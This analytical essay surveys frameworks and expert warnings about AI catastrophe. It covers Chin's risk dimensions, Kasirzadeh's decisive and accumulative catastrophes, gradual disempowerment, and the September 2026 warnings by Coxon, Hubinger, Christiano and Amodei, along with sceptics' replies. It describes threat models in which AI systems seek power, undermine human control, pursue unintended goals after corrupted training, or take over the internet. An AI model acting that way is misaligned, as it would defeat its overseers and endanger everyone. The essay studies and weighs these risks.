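| Dimension | What it describes | Cyberattacks | Geopolitical risk |
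|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether anyone means to do harm | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | Whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful | Competent | Variable |
| Entity | Whether people, AI or both cause the harm | Variable | Variable |
| Polarity | Whether the harm comes from one agent or from several interacting | Single-agent | Variable |
| Linearity | Whether causes follow a simple sequence or involve feedback and cascades | Linear | Non-linear |
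| Reach | Whether the harm stays with those involved or spreads to outsiders | Internalised | Externalised |
| Order | Whether the harm is a direct effect or a side effect of an earlier one | First-order | Second-order |

The labels help people choose countermeasures. Against intentional misuse, Chin recommends that companies check who their customers are and secure their models against theft. Neither measure would do much about an arms race, in which every government may believe it is only protecting itself. For non-linear risks, Chin suggests methods that examine a whole system, because a system can fail even when each part works as intended.

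Chin admits that the dimensions are subjective, and some of the labels are debatable. Chin labels cyberattacks as internalised, but NotPetya spread far beyond its intended target. For gradual loss of control over AI, two of the seven labels differ between Chin's text and summary table.

Chin also draws a causal pathway for each risk, from a hazard through an event to its consequences. The cyber pathway starts with a model that has hacking abilities and leads through an attack to consequences such as damaged infrastructure or more international conflict. The geopolitical pathway starts with unstable relations between states, after which almost any event could set off a war. The first pathway can therefore lead into the second, because conflict caused by a cyberattack can create the instability that leads to war. Chin's own example of combined risks is an AI race that ends with an authoritarian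 regime using AI to attack an autonomous weapons system.

A pathway shows where people could interrupt a chain. They could limit the model's abilities, strengthen the target's defences, or improve relations between the governments so that an attack doesn't lead to war. But Chin gives no probabilities or severities, and each pathway follows only one scenario. The method can help a government find things to fix, but the government still needs a ranking to decide which to pay for first.

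### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe:

- A *decisive* catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.
- An *accumulative* catastrophe begins with a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society. Eventually some further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

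Most writing about existential risk assumes that the catastrophe would be decisive. The philosopher Toby Ord even defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event".

The simplest way for moderate harms to become catastrophic is to add up. Suppose AI contributes to 25 unrelated incidents a year, each of which does $900 million of damage. None reaches California's $1 billion threshold, and each is less than a hundredth of the Delphi study's $100 billion threshold. After five years, the total damage is $112.5 billion.

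Kasirzadeh makes a stronger argument, that early harms also make later ones worse. Suppose a country's hospitals have room for 10,000 extra patients in an emergency. Every year an AI-related disruption, such as a cyberattack or a fall in tax receipts, reduces that capacity by 1,500, but nobody dies. After six years the hospitals have room for only 1,000. An epidemic then leaves 8,000 people needing a bed. The hospitals could have taken all of them in the first year, but now they must turn 7,000 away. Someone using a scale that rates events one at a time would attribute the resulting deaths to the epidemic and rate the six disruptions as fairly mild.

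*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes Kasirzadeh's full scenario as a combination of manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilisation, and violations of rights. Many rankings already list these risks separately. Even if each rating is correct, such a ranking could still leave out the danger of all of them occurring at once.

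*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) adds that such harms are hard to recognise because they can develop through everyday use without any one event clearly breaking a rule. It argues that a harm may be important even if it is hard to see. That is true, but low visibility isn't evidence that a harm is large.

### Can anyone test an accumulative account?

Kasirzadeh refers to "critical thresholds" that the accumulated harm might cross, but leaves others to work out where they are. This makes the account hard to test. If society hasn't collapsed in another 20 years, a supporter can say it hasn't reached the threshold yet, and if it does collapse, people could blame AI, the final shock or many other causes.

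Critics also complain that arguments about existential risk in general can't be tested. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares the views of prominent figures and finds that the basic disagreement between the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is over whether such arguments have any testable content. Claims about accumulative risk are harder to test than claims about a sudden takeover, which would at least be a recognisable event.

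Researchers could still test part of the account. If AI is making society less resilient, hospitals, markets and power grids should take longer to recover from shocks of a similar size as AI spreads. Recovery times that stay the same or get shorter would be evidence against the account.

Jedlička instead objects that the feedback in these scenarios only ever makes things worse. In the hospital example, doctors would complain and voters would notice, so a government might restore the lost places in the third year. Jedlička makes the same criticism of *gradual disempowerment*, a scenario by Kulveit and colleagues in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over more of the work. In both scenarios, society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which Jedlička considers unlikely given how people have reacted to earlier technologies.

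Public reactions can also do harm. Customers who believe a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and Jedlička thinks expecting very advanced AI could similarly cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. This objection is therefore a reason to think a slow, steady decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that the future is safer.

### Where loss of control overlaps with misuse

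Gradual disempowerment would be a slow loss of control over AI. In a sudden loss of control, an AI system would pursue goals its developers never intended, and people would be unable to stop it.

The Delphi study has no separate figure for this risk. Its 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities also covers misuse and accidents. This overlap is hard to avoid in a category based on abilities, because a model that can design weapons could do so for a terrorist or for its own ends. Chin's pathways include biological weapons under both misuse and sudden loss of control. Misuse can also lead to loss of control. Grey and Segerie point out that someone who corrupts a model's training could leave it with goals that nobody wanted.

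As a result, nobody can tell how much of the 21.5% represents fear of criminals and how much fear of the AI itself. These risks require different safeguards. A company can prevent the public from misusing a model by never releasing it, but it could still lose control of the model inside its own data centres.

### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote that AI developers sincerely believe their technology could kill everyone before the decade ends. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that two senior colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of this at more than 10% within ten years and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on overseeing advanced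 models, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years.

The most detailed warning came a day later from Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that there was now "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He gave two main reasons:

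- **Faster progress.** AI may soon be able to do AI research without people. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers. Christiano thinks that six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the past decade, and would result in superintelligence.
- **Unreliable goals.** Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. Researchers have long worried that this could lead agents to seek power and undermine human control, and Christiano believes recent incidents show that the problem is not just theoretical.

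Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. At a constant 4% a year, the three-year risk would be about 11.5%, so he apparently expects the later years to be more dangerous. He described the numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise or stable model.

By mid-November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slowed down. The rise from 4% to 10% in ten weeks might reflect new evidence, or it might show how rough any estimate of such a risk is.

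Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for slower development that September. According to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), he warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Veiga contrasts these dates with the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which found that existing systems showed early signs of some relevant abilities but couldn't yet cause a loss of control. The report called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

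### How sceptics replied

Many replies questioned the motives behind the warnings. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warnings as a "doom loop", according to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026). Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that a technology powerful enough to kill everyone also sounds worth a huge investment, and that the fantasy distracts from damage AI is already doing. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, similarly called extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed.

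This criticism is more convincing when applied to companies than to Coxon, who says he left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested. But he could be sincere and still be wrong, and people who fear AI may be especially likely to take jobs in AI safety. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI risk council, called the arguments "sci-fi" and said they help AI companies recruit certain kinds of people.

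Sceptics also complain that the warnings are vague. Coxon admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", and Chin notes that people who warn of a sudden takeover usually present it as the default result of building superintelligence without describing the physical steps. The usual reply is that there are many possible routes to disaster, so the argument doesn't depend on any one of them. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites several researchers who take this view. This is reasonable, but a long list of routes is evidence of high risk only if at least some of them are plausible.

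Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are also open to doubt. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes figures as high as 99.99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gives 10–20% but says that anyone who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". Some estimates cover only human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control that people survive.

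The biggest disagreement is about whether AI could improve itself as fast as Christiano fears. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming agents. Other critics expect that shortages of computing power, the pace of physical experiments or limits on self-improvement will slow AI research even after it is automated. Christiano accepts that the evidence is very uncertain, but thinks it suggests that the feedback from self-improvement might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power.

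OpenAI has predicted that AI could be capable of fully automating AI research within 18 months. If that happens and progress hardly speeds up, the case for expecting a sudden loss of control in the near term will be much weaker. If progress speeds up sharply, sceptics of that case will have lost their best argument, but there may be only a few months left to act.
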